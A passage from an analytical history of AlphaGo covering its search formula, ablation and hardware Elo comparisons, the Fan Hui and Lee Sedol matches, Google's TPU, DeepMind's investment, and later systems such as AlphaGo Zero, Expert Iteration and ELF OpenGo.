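| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.30 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For B, the bonus is 5 × 0.30 × √100 / 37 = 0.41. B has the highest total, so the next simulation follows it. Suppose the value network rates the new position at +0.30 for the player who chose B, but the rollout ends in a loss for that player. The combined value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. B's average falls from 0.20 to 0.185 and its visit count rises to 37, so its total drops to 0.58. A's total is still 0.59, so the next simulation follows A.

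Move D shows how the prior narrows the search. UCT normally tries every legal move once before trying any move twice, which takes about 250 simulations in a Go position. If the other averages stayed the same, AlphaGo would first try D after about a thousand simulations. Darkforest, by contrast, never searched a move outside its network's first few choices.

The networks were so slow that DeepMind had to design the search around them. As in the 2014 experiments, CPUs kept running rollouts while GPUs evaluated the networks. Each of up to 40 parallel search threads could run about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board, but two GPUs could run the policy network on only about 400 positions a second, at 4.8 milliseconds each. AlphaGo therefore added a position to the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, and adjusted this threshold during play to match the speed of the GPUs.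 Until the policy network's output arrived, the program used priors from a simpler pattern-based policy.

AlphaGo did not use the RAVE estimates that had helped MoGo so much, because they brought no clear benefit once a policy network supplied the priors. It also had no opening book. But its way of using a value function came from the 1990s, and Silver and colleagues trace it to truncated rollouts like those Tesauro and Galperin used in backgammon. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate of each position at the edge of the search tree with the result of a full rollout from that position.

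### What each part added

DeepMind measured the parts by removing them. Each version below had 5 seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Crazy Stone had the same time and 32 CPUs:

| Program | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
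| Without the policy network | no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | no | no | yes | 1,929 |
| Value network alone | no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone | yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| Rollouts alone | no | no | yes | 1,457 |

Every version of AlphaGo used search except the one that had only the policy network, which chose moves from the network's probabilities. In the versions without a policy network, the pattern-based policy supplied the prior move probabilities that guided the search.

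With rollouts alone, AlphaGo was 472 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone, so its advantage came from the networks rather than from a better MCTS program of the old kind. Adding the policity network to this version raised it by 959 points, and adding the value network raised it by 620. Adding both raised it by 1,433, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. The networks therefore did largely different jobs, as expected if the policy network narrows the search tree and the value network makes it shallower.

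Search was just as important. The policy network by itself scored 1,517, between Pachi and the best commercial programs. A complete search, which used the same network to suggest moves and then checked them, scored 1,373 points higher.

AlphaGo without the value network is the closest version to what other groups could have built after December 2014, since the policy network's design was public by then. On DeepMind's scale, it was 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about two amateur dan grades. It would probably still have lost to Fan Hui, who was 492 points ahead of it, a gap that implies it would win about 6% of games. If 176 GPUs had added 250 points to its rating, as they did for the complete program, it would still have been expected to win only 20% of games, and would have had a 6% chance of winning at least three out of five. The value network is therefore the best candidate for the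 part that other programs lacked in 2015.

Rollouts also remained valuable, even though the value network evaluated single positions more accurately. Removing them lowered the program's rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network did. One reason is that the program could run dozens of rollouts in the time it took to evaluate one position with the value network. Another is that the two methods make different mistakes. For example, if the value network's errors had a variance of 1, the rollouts' errors had a variance of 1.5, and the errors were independent, the average of the two estimates would have an error variance of (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625, lower than either. The complete program won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only rollouts or only the value network.

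The exact rating differences are uncertain. Based on their ratings, the version without the value network should have won 80% of its games against the version without rollouts, but it won 61%. Some pairs of programs also played few games. Without a handicap, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, which shows that it was much stronger but not by how much. To get closer results, DeepMind gave the other programs four handicap stones, and AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

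The test also favors the complete program, because DeepMind had chosen the search settings for that version and not for the others. All the results apply to 2015 hardware. On a much slower machine, the networks would have evaluated fewer positions per move and contributed less.

### What more processors added

In a second test, DeepMind kept the trained networks and the search method but changed the number of processors. Each version had 2 seconds per move:

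| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, while the next six added only 152 in total. DeepMind doesn't explain why the second GPU helped so much. The most likely reason is that a single GPU had to run both networks for 40 search threads, so the tree grew slowly and many of the networks' results arrived too late to be useful. GPUs also need enough search threads to keep them busy. With 8 GPUs but only one thread, AlphaGo scored 2,203, almost as low as with one GPU and 40 threads.

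Even with one GPU and 2 seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, so it needed very little special hardware to be the strongest Go program in the world. It needed more to beat Fan Hui. The ratings imply that a version with two GPUs would have won about 27% of its games against him, and a version with eight about 47%.

The larger system played the match against Fan. Going from 8 to 176 GPUs is about four and a half doublings, and the number of CPUs grew by a similar factor, so each doubling added roughly 56 points. MoGo had gained about the same from each doubling at the top of its range. The networks made AlphaGo far stronger at a given amount of computing power, but adding more still brought diminishing returns. One machine with eight GPUs was already close to Fan's level, with about a 45% chance of winning at least three of five games against him. The larger system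 raised that chance to about 93%.

Running AlphaGo on 8 GPUs instead of 176 lowered its rating by 250 Elo points, about half the drop from removing the value network. This is fairly strong evidence that AlphaGo did not need a data centre to play. The comparison does not cover training, though, and Google DeepMind wrote in January 2016 that the whole project had required "a huge amount of compute power".

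The two tests can be compared only approximately, because the complete program on one machine is rated 2,890 in both, although it had 5 seconds per move in the first and 2 seconds in the second. More importantly, nearly all the ratings come from games between programs, often between versions of AlphaGo with the same networks. Like MoGo's results against itself, these ratings may overstate how much extra hardware helps against a human.

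### The match against Fan Hui

Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match and described it in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones on a real board and entered Fan's replies into the computer. In the formal games, played in the mornings, each player had an hour, followed by three 30-second overtime periods. In the informal afternoon games, each player had only the three overtime periods. Before the match, Fan chose these conditions and agreed that only the formal games would decide the result.

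AlphaGo won the formal games 5 to 0 and the informal games 3 to 2. The first formal game was quiet and close, and AlphaGo won it by 2.5 points according to Silver and colleagues, or 1.5 according to Manning. Fan used all his main time and reached his last overtime period, while AlphaGo used about 45 minutes. Fan resigned the other four formal games.

Fan's two wins came in fast, informal games, on the first and last days. Ten games are too few to show that AlphaGo needed more time than he did. If AlphaGo's two losses fell at random among the ten games, both would be in the informal games 22% of the time. Fan thought longer games would have helped him, because AlphaGo's quick replies left him little time to think during its turns.

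The formal games were less one-sided than the score. In the third, AlphaGo gave away a large corner for too little, and Manning reports that its position was bad. Fan then made what Manning calls "a catastrophic overplay", lost his advantage and went for a walk to compose himself. He also made serious mistakes in the second and fifth games. Afterwards he told Scientific American that human players get tired and feel pressure, while the program was so stable that "it seems like a wall".

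Manning had expected Fan to win and thought professional-level programs were about ten years away. He had played AlphaGo before the match and lost by about 17 points, but he noticed some elementary errors and was not convinced it was as strong as a professional. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who studied four of the formal games for the British Go Journal, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but could not tell by how much. She doubted it was ready for the world's best players.

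## 2014 to March 2016: the people, money and chips behind the Lee Sedol match

Before 2014, lone programmers and small university groups wrote nearly all the strong Go programs. DeepMind hired people from these groups, had them work with neural network specialists and gave them Google's computers. If a lack of investment was what held Go programs back, somebody could have done this several years earlier with much the same result.

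### From two researchers to twenty authors

David Silver began working on Go before MCTS existed. He recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* that he left a games start-up, spent a year reading, and then asked Richard Sutton, the inventor of TD learning, to supervise a thesis on computer Go. Sutton taught at the University of Alberta, which also had a strong games group. Aja Huang later worked there as a postdoctoral fellow, according to the University of Alberta's *Deep minds master the game of Go*. He is the Shih-Chieh Huang who, with Martin Müller, tested Go programs on seki and double fights, and he had written Erica, which won the full-board event at the 2010 Computer Olympiad.

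Demis Hassabis and two others founded DeepMind in 2010. According to University of Alberta course notes, Silver advised the company from the start and joined it full time in 2013. He and Huang began the Go project that year, before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million, according to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*. But most of the work came after the purchase. In *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* (Haikara, 2016), Chris Maddison describes a small project that grew to an industrial scale in two years, with many researchers and engineers. Silver also says the work before the Lee match took about two years.

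AlphaGo did not take an unusual amount of labour. The *Nature* article has 20 authors, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* gives that as the size of the team. Silver told IT Brew that the core team never had more than about 12 people. If it grew steadily from two to 12 over two years, its members put in about 14 person-years. Rémi Coulom had by then worked on Crazy Stone for ten years, though not full time, and IBM had kept a team on Deep Blue for more than a decade.

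The team's mix of skills was more unusual, and it let them divide jobs that a lone programmer like Coulom had to do in turn. Silver knew reinforcement learning, Huang knew tree search and was a 6-dan amateur, and Ioannis Antonoglou worked on making the networks run efficiently on the available chips. Others tried new network designs and compared the results on an internal leaderboard. Maddison told Haikara that he was not a particularly strong Go player and had not needed to be.

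### What the money paid for

The price Google paid for DeepMind is a poor guide to the cost of AlphaGo, because Google was buying a whole laboratory. The three training stages that DeepMind reported used 50 GPUs for about 29 days, or about 35,000 GPU-hours. Training would have cost about $31,000 at the 90 cents an hour that Amazon charged for comparable GPUs when it began renting them out in September 2016. This estimate excludes the cost of the 30 million self-play games and every failed experiment. Even if the true figure was twenty times higher, it would be about a thousandth of what Google paid for the company.

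A good university department could have found $31,000, but it would have had more trouble paying a dozen salaries with no product to sell at the end, and paying for failures such as the first value network, which memorised its training games. Go programs had a small market, so a company needed another reason to pay for one. DeepMind paid because it wanted a test for general methods. In a 2026 podcast quoted in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, Thore Graepel called Go "the perfect challenge for AI" because its simple rules lead to complex play. DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the company's real goal was to speed up science, and that the win in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for it.

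Some observers think little except this effort was missing. Scientific American found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in AlphaGo's algorithms, only known methods and superb engineering. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, makes a milder version of this point in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean 2026), where she says most of the pieces are familiar to her students. But courses now teach AlphaGo, so this is weak evidence about what was familiar in 2014. Scientific American also describes the value network without counting it as new, although Coulom thought it the most original idea in the *Nature* article. The network worked only after DeepMind learned why its first version had failed. Still, a team that can afford several failures is more likely to find such a fix, so money helped to produce the idea in this case.

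### Google's own chip

Training a neural network adjusts its weights by tiny amounts, so it requires fairly precise numbers. Inference applies the finished weights to new inputs, as AlphaGo does when it evaluates a position during a game, and rough numbers are usually good enough. Google designed its first tensor processing unit (TPU) only for inference. The chip works mainly with 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values. If a network's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the chip stores them as whole numbers from −127 to 127, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for 0.299.

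Rough numbers need only small circuits. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Google's engineers could therefore fit a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers on one chip. Each multiplier holds a weight, multiplies it by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum that moves on to the next multiplier. The grid does 65,536 of these steps in each cycle and runs 700 million cycles a second, which is 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Each of the two processors on the Nvidia K80, a GPU card that many researchers used in 2015, could do at most 2.8 trillion operations a second in the configuration Google tested.

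A chip this fast often has to wait for weights to arrive from memory. To avoid waiting, the TPU has to use each weight about 1,350 times after loading it. Go networks suit it well because a convolutional layer applies each weight at all 361 points of the board. If the chip processes eight positions together, it uses each weight 8 × 361 = 2,888 times. Jouppi and colleagues timed six of Google's networks, including AlphaGo's. They do not identify AlphaGo's in their results, but only one of the six uses each weight exactly 2,888 times. On that network, the TPU reached 86 trillion operations a second and ran 25 times as fast as one K80 processor.

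Google built the TPU to meet projected demand from voice search, not for Go. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double the computing capacity of its data centres. They designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months. Jouppi (2016) wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that by May 2016 the chips had been running for more than a year, so Google had them by the spring of 2015.

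The public knew nothing about the TPU until that announcement. During the Lee match, Business Insider reported that AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, the figures for the October system. In the May announcement, Jouppi wrote that TPUs had let AlphaGo think much faster and look further ahead between moves. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016) quotes a description of the chip as AlphaGo's "secret sauce". In *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (2017), Jouppi called TPUs instrumental in the victory. None of these statements gave a figure for how much weaker AlphaGo would have been without TPUs.

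AlphaGo beat Fan Hui using ordinary GPUs, although Google's data centres already had TPUs by then. TPUs therefore don't explain that win, whatever they contributed to the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016.

### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee

DeepMind changed several things between October and March. The figures here come from Silver and colleagues in their 2017 article on AlphaGo Zero, except for the power ratings, which Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, show in a chart:

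| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running the networks | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs |
| Rated power of those chips | over 40,000 watts | about 10,000 watts |
| Filters per layer | 192 | 256 |
| Games used to train the value network | played by the policy network | played quickly by AlphaGo itself |
| Rounds of such games | one | several |
| Elo at 5 seconds per move | 3,144 | 3,739 |

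The new training games probably mattered a great deal. A value network learns to predict the results of games between the players that generated its training data. In October those players were policy networks that chose moves without looking ahead and sometimes misread local fights. Suppose White can win a position with correct play, but the policy network goes wrong and loses 30% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the value network learns 0.4 for a position whose true value is 1. If AlphaGo plays the same position with its full search and goes wrong only 10% of the time, the average is 0.8.

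DeepMind could then repeat the process. AlphaGo played fast games against itself, the team trained a new value network on the results, and AlphaGo used that network in its search to play better games for the next round. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Lee trained over several months, and they describe this loop as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero.

The program gained 595 points, so by the standard formula the March version would win about 97% of games against the October version. DeepMind never published a test that separated the effects of the chips and the training, but its earlier results allow a rough estimate.

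If one TPU matched 25 K80 processors on AlphaGo's network, 48 TPUs matched about 1,200. DeepMind did not say which GPUs it used in October, but if they were similar to K80 processors, the March system had about seven times as much computing power for its networks. AlphaGo's search speed gives a roughly similar estimate. Silver said in a 2017 talk, which Okun reported for the American Go Association, that AlphaGo Lee examined 100,000 moves a second. The October system's GPUs could evaluate about 37,000 positions a second, at 4.8 milliseconds each, and the larger network took about one and a half times as long per position. Examining 100,000 positions a second would take four times the October system's computing power if AlphaGo ran one network on each position, and eight times if it ran both.

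In DeepMind's October tests, each doubling of hardware had added about 56 Elo points between 8 and 176 GPUs, and about 42 beyond that. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so the faster chips should have added 120 to 160 points. The larger networks probably added a little more. In October a policy network with 256 filters had won 55% of games against the match network when both guided a search on the same hardware, which is worth 35 points. The faster chips and larger networks together account for between a quarter and a third of the rise, and better training accounts for most of the rest.

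This estimate could be too low. TPUs can't train a network, but they can play the games it trains on, and self-play with a search takes far more computation than self-play with a policy network alone. If each move needed 100 evaluations instead of one, a million games would take as much network computation as 100 million games with one evaluation per move. DeepMind has not disclosed whether it used TPUs for those games. The estimate could also be too high, because the October tests added CPUs as well as GPUs, and faster chips for the networks don't speed up rollouts. The 595 points also come from games between programs, which tend to exaggerate differences between versions of the same program.

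### The match in Seoul

Professionals who studied AlphaGo's October games against Fan gave it a 5% to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Lee expected to win 5 to 0, or 4 to 1 on a bad day. AlphaGo's team was unsure how it would do. Maddison said from Seoul that the games against Fan were their only measure of its strength against humans, though internal tests had given them some confidence.

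The professionals' estimate can be converted into ratings. A 5% to 10% chance means that Lee was 380 to 510 points stronger than AlphaGo Fan. The following table shows what AlphaGo's chances would then have been with different parts of the winter's improvements, taking 140 points as the contribution of the faster chips:

| Version | Points gained since October | Expected share of wins against Lee |
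|---|---|---|
| October version | 0 | 5% to 10% |
| With faster chips only | 140 | 10% to 20% |
| With new and larger networks only | 455 | 42% to 60% |
| With both (AlphaGo Lee) | 595 | 62% to 77% |

AlphaGo won four of the five games, which fits the last row, but a result from so few games is also consistent with the row above. The professionals based their estimate on only five published games, so it is rough. If it was about right, TPUs turned an even match into one that AlphaGo was likely to win, but they would not have been enough for the October version to beat Lee. It is fair to call TPUs instrumental only in that sense.

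In the second game, AlphaGo placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, where commentators thought no human would play. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000, so the policy network, which had learned from human games, was steering the search away from the move. In the October formula, the bonus for an untried move is 5 × P × √N, where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations so far. With P = 0.0001, the bonus reaches 0.2 after 160,000 simulations, which take less than two seconds at 100,000 a second. If the best of the other moves had a total (average result plus bonus) of about 0.2, the search would then try the unlikely move. If that move did well, its average result would bring it more simulations. Maddison similarly says that human preferences guide the search at first,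 but better results can outweigh them.

In the fourth game Lee found a move of the same kind, a wedge between two black stones. AlphaGo had given this move, his 78th, a 1 in 10,000 chance, and it went on to lose. Silver cancelled the team's sightseeing trip the next day so they could look for a bug. They found none, and Antonoglou told IT Brew that "the bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous [presumably ingenious] move". Even running on 48 TPUs, the search had not found a good reply. To judge such a move, a program must try it and follow the fight far enough to see that it works, and its networks may misjudge the positions along the way. Silver said that AlphaGo Lee looked up to 50 moves ahead, but only along the few lines its networks favoured.

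AlphaGo won the fifth game. It had beaten one of the world's best players while examining a thousandth as many moves per second as Deep Blue, by Silver's figures.

### The teams that followed

How much DeepMind's investment mattered depends on how soon somebody else would have done the same. Silver and colleagues published their methods in detail on 27 January 2016, and Huang sent the article and the Fan games to the Computer-Go mailing list that day. From then on, other teams could follow those methods and knew that they worked.

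Coulom released a version of Crazy Stone with a deep policy network in May 2016. It played at the level of a strong amateur, like Facebook's Darkforest. In March, just before the Lee match, the Japanese media company Dwango had announced a larger project to support Zen's programmers, Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, together with researchers from the University of Tokyo. The new program was called DeepZenGo. On 20 November 2016 it beat Cho Chikun, a 60-year-old 9 dan who had won more Japanese titles than anyone else, in a game without a handicap, but it lost the other two games of the match. DeepZenGo ran on one machine with four GPUs.

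Tencent, a Chinese internet company, began work on its program Fine Art in March 2016. By November Fine Art was beating leading professionals in fast games online. In March 2017 it won the UEC Cup, a computer tournament in Tokyo, ahead of DeepZenGo, and then beat the 7-dan professional Ryo Ichiriki in an even game. A few days earlier DeepZenGo had lost to two of the best players from China and South Korea but had beaten Yuta Iyama, the leading player in Japan.

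So a second team reached professional strength about ten months after the article appeared, and 13 months after AlphaGo beat Fan. DeepMind must have brought the result forward by at least 13 months, because the later teams learned so much from its work. Kato, for example, had given up on value networks until he read that DeepMind had trained one. AlphaGo also helped these teams find money. Dwango's stated aim was to catch up with AlphaGo, and Tencent started its project in the month of the Lee match.

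Without DeepMind's example, the most likely candidates to beat a professional first were Coulom, the Zen team on its old budget, and Facebook's two researchers. By January 2016 they had, or could soon have built, a deep policy network joined to MCTS, but they still needed a good value network. DeepMind had gone from a policy network to a win over a professional in ten months, with about ten people and 50 GPUs. A smaller group taking two to three times as long, starting from January 2016, would have beaten a professional between late 2017 and the middle of 2018. It might have beaten somebody of Lee's strength within another year.

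On this estimate, DeepMind brought the first win over a professional forward by two to three years. This assumes that others would still have had the 2014 policy network. DeepMind's researchers helped create it, but Clark and Storkey had independently built a similar one. The multiplier is a guess, and a rich company might have joined sooner. But even if the smaller group had taken five times as long as DeepMind, it would have succeeded by early 2020, well before 2024, the date implied by Coulom's 2014 guess of ten years.

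The binding-constraint test instead requires an estimate of how much sooner AlphaGo would have come if the investment had arrived earlier. DeepMind needed about 20 months from early 2014, when the project began to grow, to the win over Fan. Suppose another company had assembled a similar team in late 2012, just after the ImageNet result, and worked at the same speed. Its program would have beaten a professional in the summer of 2014, about 15 months before AlphaGo did, or a little later given the slower GPUs of the time.

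Before late 2012, few researchers expected large neural networks to play good Go, so a rich team would most likely have hired more people to write rollout rules and bought more processors to run them. The ImageNet result also helps to explain why the money came when it did. Google bought DeepMind little more than a year later, when large technology companies were competing to hire people who could train deep networks, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in the same period. Investment in deep learning could have come about a year earlier, but hardly much before that, because the evidence that persuaded companies to pay for it did not yet exist.

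## 2017 to 2026: later programs show which ingredients were needed

DeepMind kept rebuilding AlphaGo after the Lee match, and other groups soon trained similar programs with far less money. Each new program left out or replaced some part of the 2015 design, which helps show which parts a professional-strength program needed.

In January 2017 a version called AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against the strongest professionals. Later that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games and beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

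### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position and its recent history, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v for the player to move. Silver and colleagues started with random weights and had the program repeat four steps:

1. Search: in each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of MCTS, with almost the same selection formula as in 2015. The network's p supplies the priors, and its v judges each new position. Some random noise in the priors gives every move a chance.
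2. Play: the share of simulations that a move received becomes its search probability π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program chooses at random according to π, and after that it plays the most-visited move.
3. Record: when the game ends, the program stores every position together with π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Train: the training rule adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

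After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating self-play games.

The loop works because the search corrects some of the network's mistakes, so π is usually a better guide than p. Training then teaches the network to find in one evaluation some of what took the search 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from better priors and values, so it can correct subtler mistakes.

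Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third penalises large weights θ, with c = 0.0001, to discourage memorising.

Suppose the search gives three moves 1,120, 320 and 160 of its simulations, so π is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network had assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and had valued the position at v = 0.4. The player to move goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second is 0.89, and its minimum possible value is 0.80. Training raises the score of the first move in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5, lowers the scores of the other two in proportion to 0.1 each, and raises v.

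AlphaGo Zero's training data included every position of each game, a practice that had led DeepMind's first value network to memorise games in 2015. But AlphaGo Zero constantly generated new games. Its first full run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, or about a billion positions at 200 moves per game. Training drew 1.4 billion positions from them, so the network trained on each position only once or twice on average and had little opportunity to memorise it.

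### What DeepMind could leave out

AlphaGo Zero's network received only the current and recent positions of the stones, without the input planes for liberties, captures and ladders that AlphaGo had used. Its search used no rollouts. The program was allowed to fill in its own eyes, which all earlier programs had ruled out. It was still given the rules, and its designers used the board's grid structure and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

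In October 2015, AlphaGo lost 713 Elo points when DeepMind removed its rollouts. Two years later, a better network made rollouts unnecessary, so they seem to have been a substitute for good evaluation rather than a requirement of Go.

Human games were useful but not necessary. Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to the self-taught one on KGS games. It predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but the self-taught program beat it after less than 24 hours of training. This finding does little to explain why AlphaGo didn't come earlier, because Go programmers had had plenty of human games since at least 2006.

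### The same loop in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber, at University College London, described a similar loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* in May 2017, five months before the AlphaGo Zero article. In their method, called Expert Iteration, the tree search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it and then guides the next search.

They tested it in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. On a 9 by 9 board, they first trained a network to imitate a plain MCTS program that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without looking ahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that program. When they used the network to guide the search, it won 97% of its games against the plain search, a gain of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the plain search's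 simulations gave a win rate of only 56%, a gain of 42 points.

Starting from nothing and repeating the loop, Anthony and colleagues produced a program that beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion. A value network needed more than 100,000 independent games. Even on this small board, they lacked the computing power to play that many with the full search, so they used games that the network played without searching.

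The loop also resembled earlier methods. Silver and colleagues describe it as a form of policy iteration, a method from 1960 that alternates between estimating how well a policy does and improving it. By 2014, another group had trained a network to imitate MCTS in Atari video games, but had not used the network to improve the search.

### Deeper networks and one network instead of two

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. The match version of 2015 used 13 layers, one after another. AlphaGo Zero's network consisted of residual blocks, each a pair of layers whose output F(x) is added to their input x:

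y = x + F(x).

If changing x would not help, a block can learn to make F(x) close to zero and pass x on almost unchanged. Extra layers therefore do less harm, and training corrections can reach the early layers through the addition in each block. AlphaGo Zero had 20 such blocks in its first run and 40 in its second. Image recognition researchers introduced the design in December 2015, two months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

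Silver and colleagues tested the network design separately from the training loop. They trained four networks on the same collection of AlphaGo Zero's games and gave each the same search and 5 seconds per move. Using residual blocks instead of ordinary layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The combined network saves time because one evaluation produces both the policy and the value, but Silver and colleagues think the more important benefit is that learning both tasks gives the network a more general representation of the position.

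In October 2015, DeepMind measured a gain of about 56 points per doubling of hardware. At that rate, gaining 1,200 points from hardware alone would have taken more than 20 doublings. The test may overstate the new design's gain, because the older design ran without the rollouts and hand-made inputs it had used in AlphaGo Lee. But Master, which combined the new design with rollouts and hand-made inputs, was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee while using a twelfth as many TPUs.

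### Less hardware to play, more to train

All the programs in DeepMind's 2017 comparison had 5 seconds per move, except for the last entry, which was AlphaGo Zero's network playing its most likely move without any search:

| Program | Chips used in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
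| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | one evaluation per move | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat Master by 89 games to 11 in a match with two hours per player, slightly better than the ratings predict.

Search still added 2,130 rating points in play, and the training loop could not have worked without it. But the network alone was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan with all its GPUs. It was also 147 points above DeepMind's 2016 rating for Fan Hui, which implies a win rate of about 70% against him. (AlphaGo Fan's rating is nearly the same in both articles, so the two scales seem to match.) The true win rate could be lower, because the network's rating comes from games between programs, and a human might find tactical mistakes that the network cannot catch without search.

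One evaluation of the 40-block network takes about 17 billion multiplications, which an ordinary desktop computer of the late 2000s could have done in well under a minute. With the finished weights, such a computer could probably have played at about Fan Hui's level at a normal tournament pace. The hardware of those years was therefore probably fast enough to play professional-level Go, though it may have been too slow to train such a network.

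Training compute rose steeply while the compute used in play fell. For the value network of 2015, DeepMind's program played 30 million games with one network evaluation per move. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games, but at 1,600 simulations per move they needed about 260 times as many evaluations. The 40-day run, with 29 million games, needed about 1,500 times as many, and each evaluation took more compute because the network was larger. DeepMind did not disclose how many machines played these games, but at the reported 0.4 seconds per move, the three-day run would have kept about 1,500 searches going at once throughout.

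Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo's growing efficiency first to better hardware and then to better algorithms. Their chart compares the power ratings of the chips used in play, so it does not show the growth in training.

A program can be strong because of long training or long search, and each can partly replace the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off by training many programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's simplified successor to AlphaGo Zero, on Hex boards of different sizes. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play at the same strength using roughly a tenth of the compute during play. For example, if a program trained for ten days needs 100 seconds per move to reach a certain level, one trained for 100 days on the same machines would need about 10 seconds.

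This trade-off helps explain how AlphaGo Zero could run on four TPUs, although its design had also changed. It also means that a laboratory with slow machines could have made up for a weak search by training for longer, but only if it had enough machines for the training. Jones also found that results on small boards predicted the computation needed on larger ones, so researchers can estimate the cost of a large project before starting it.

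### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero in public

DeepMind described AlphaZero in December 2017. It learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and it skipped the test matches between successive networks. In Go, it needed eight hours of training to match the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, using 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games.

DeepMind published neither its code nor its trained networks, so other groups had to reconstruct them. Yuandong Tian, who had written Darkforest with Yan Zhu, led a reconstruction at Facebook. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs to produce about 20 million self-play games. The entire run took about 16 days, although the paper's introduction gives 9 days, and the team chose its final network from shortly before the end of the run.

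An earlier prototype won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals, including Shin Jinseo of South Korea, then ranked fifth. It ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds per move and did not compute during its opponents' turns, while the professionals had no time limit.

Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search added about 200 Elo points even to ELF OpenGo's final network. AlphaGo Fan had gained only 56 points per doubling of GPUs beyond 8. The two figures are hard to compare because the programs searched different numbers of positions, but the ELF OpenGo result shows that more computation during play still helped. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, which beginners learn early.

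Volunteers ran the training games for Leela Zero, a project started by the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, on their own computers rather than in a company's data centre. With 50 seconds per move, Facebook's prototype beat the Leela Zero network of April 2018 by 980 games to 18, but Tian and colleagues still describe Leela Zero as superhuman. The project shows that once DeepMind had published the method, volunteers could replace a large hardware budget if they were willing to wait longer.

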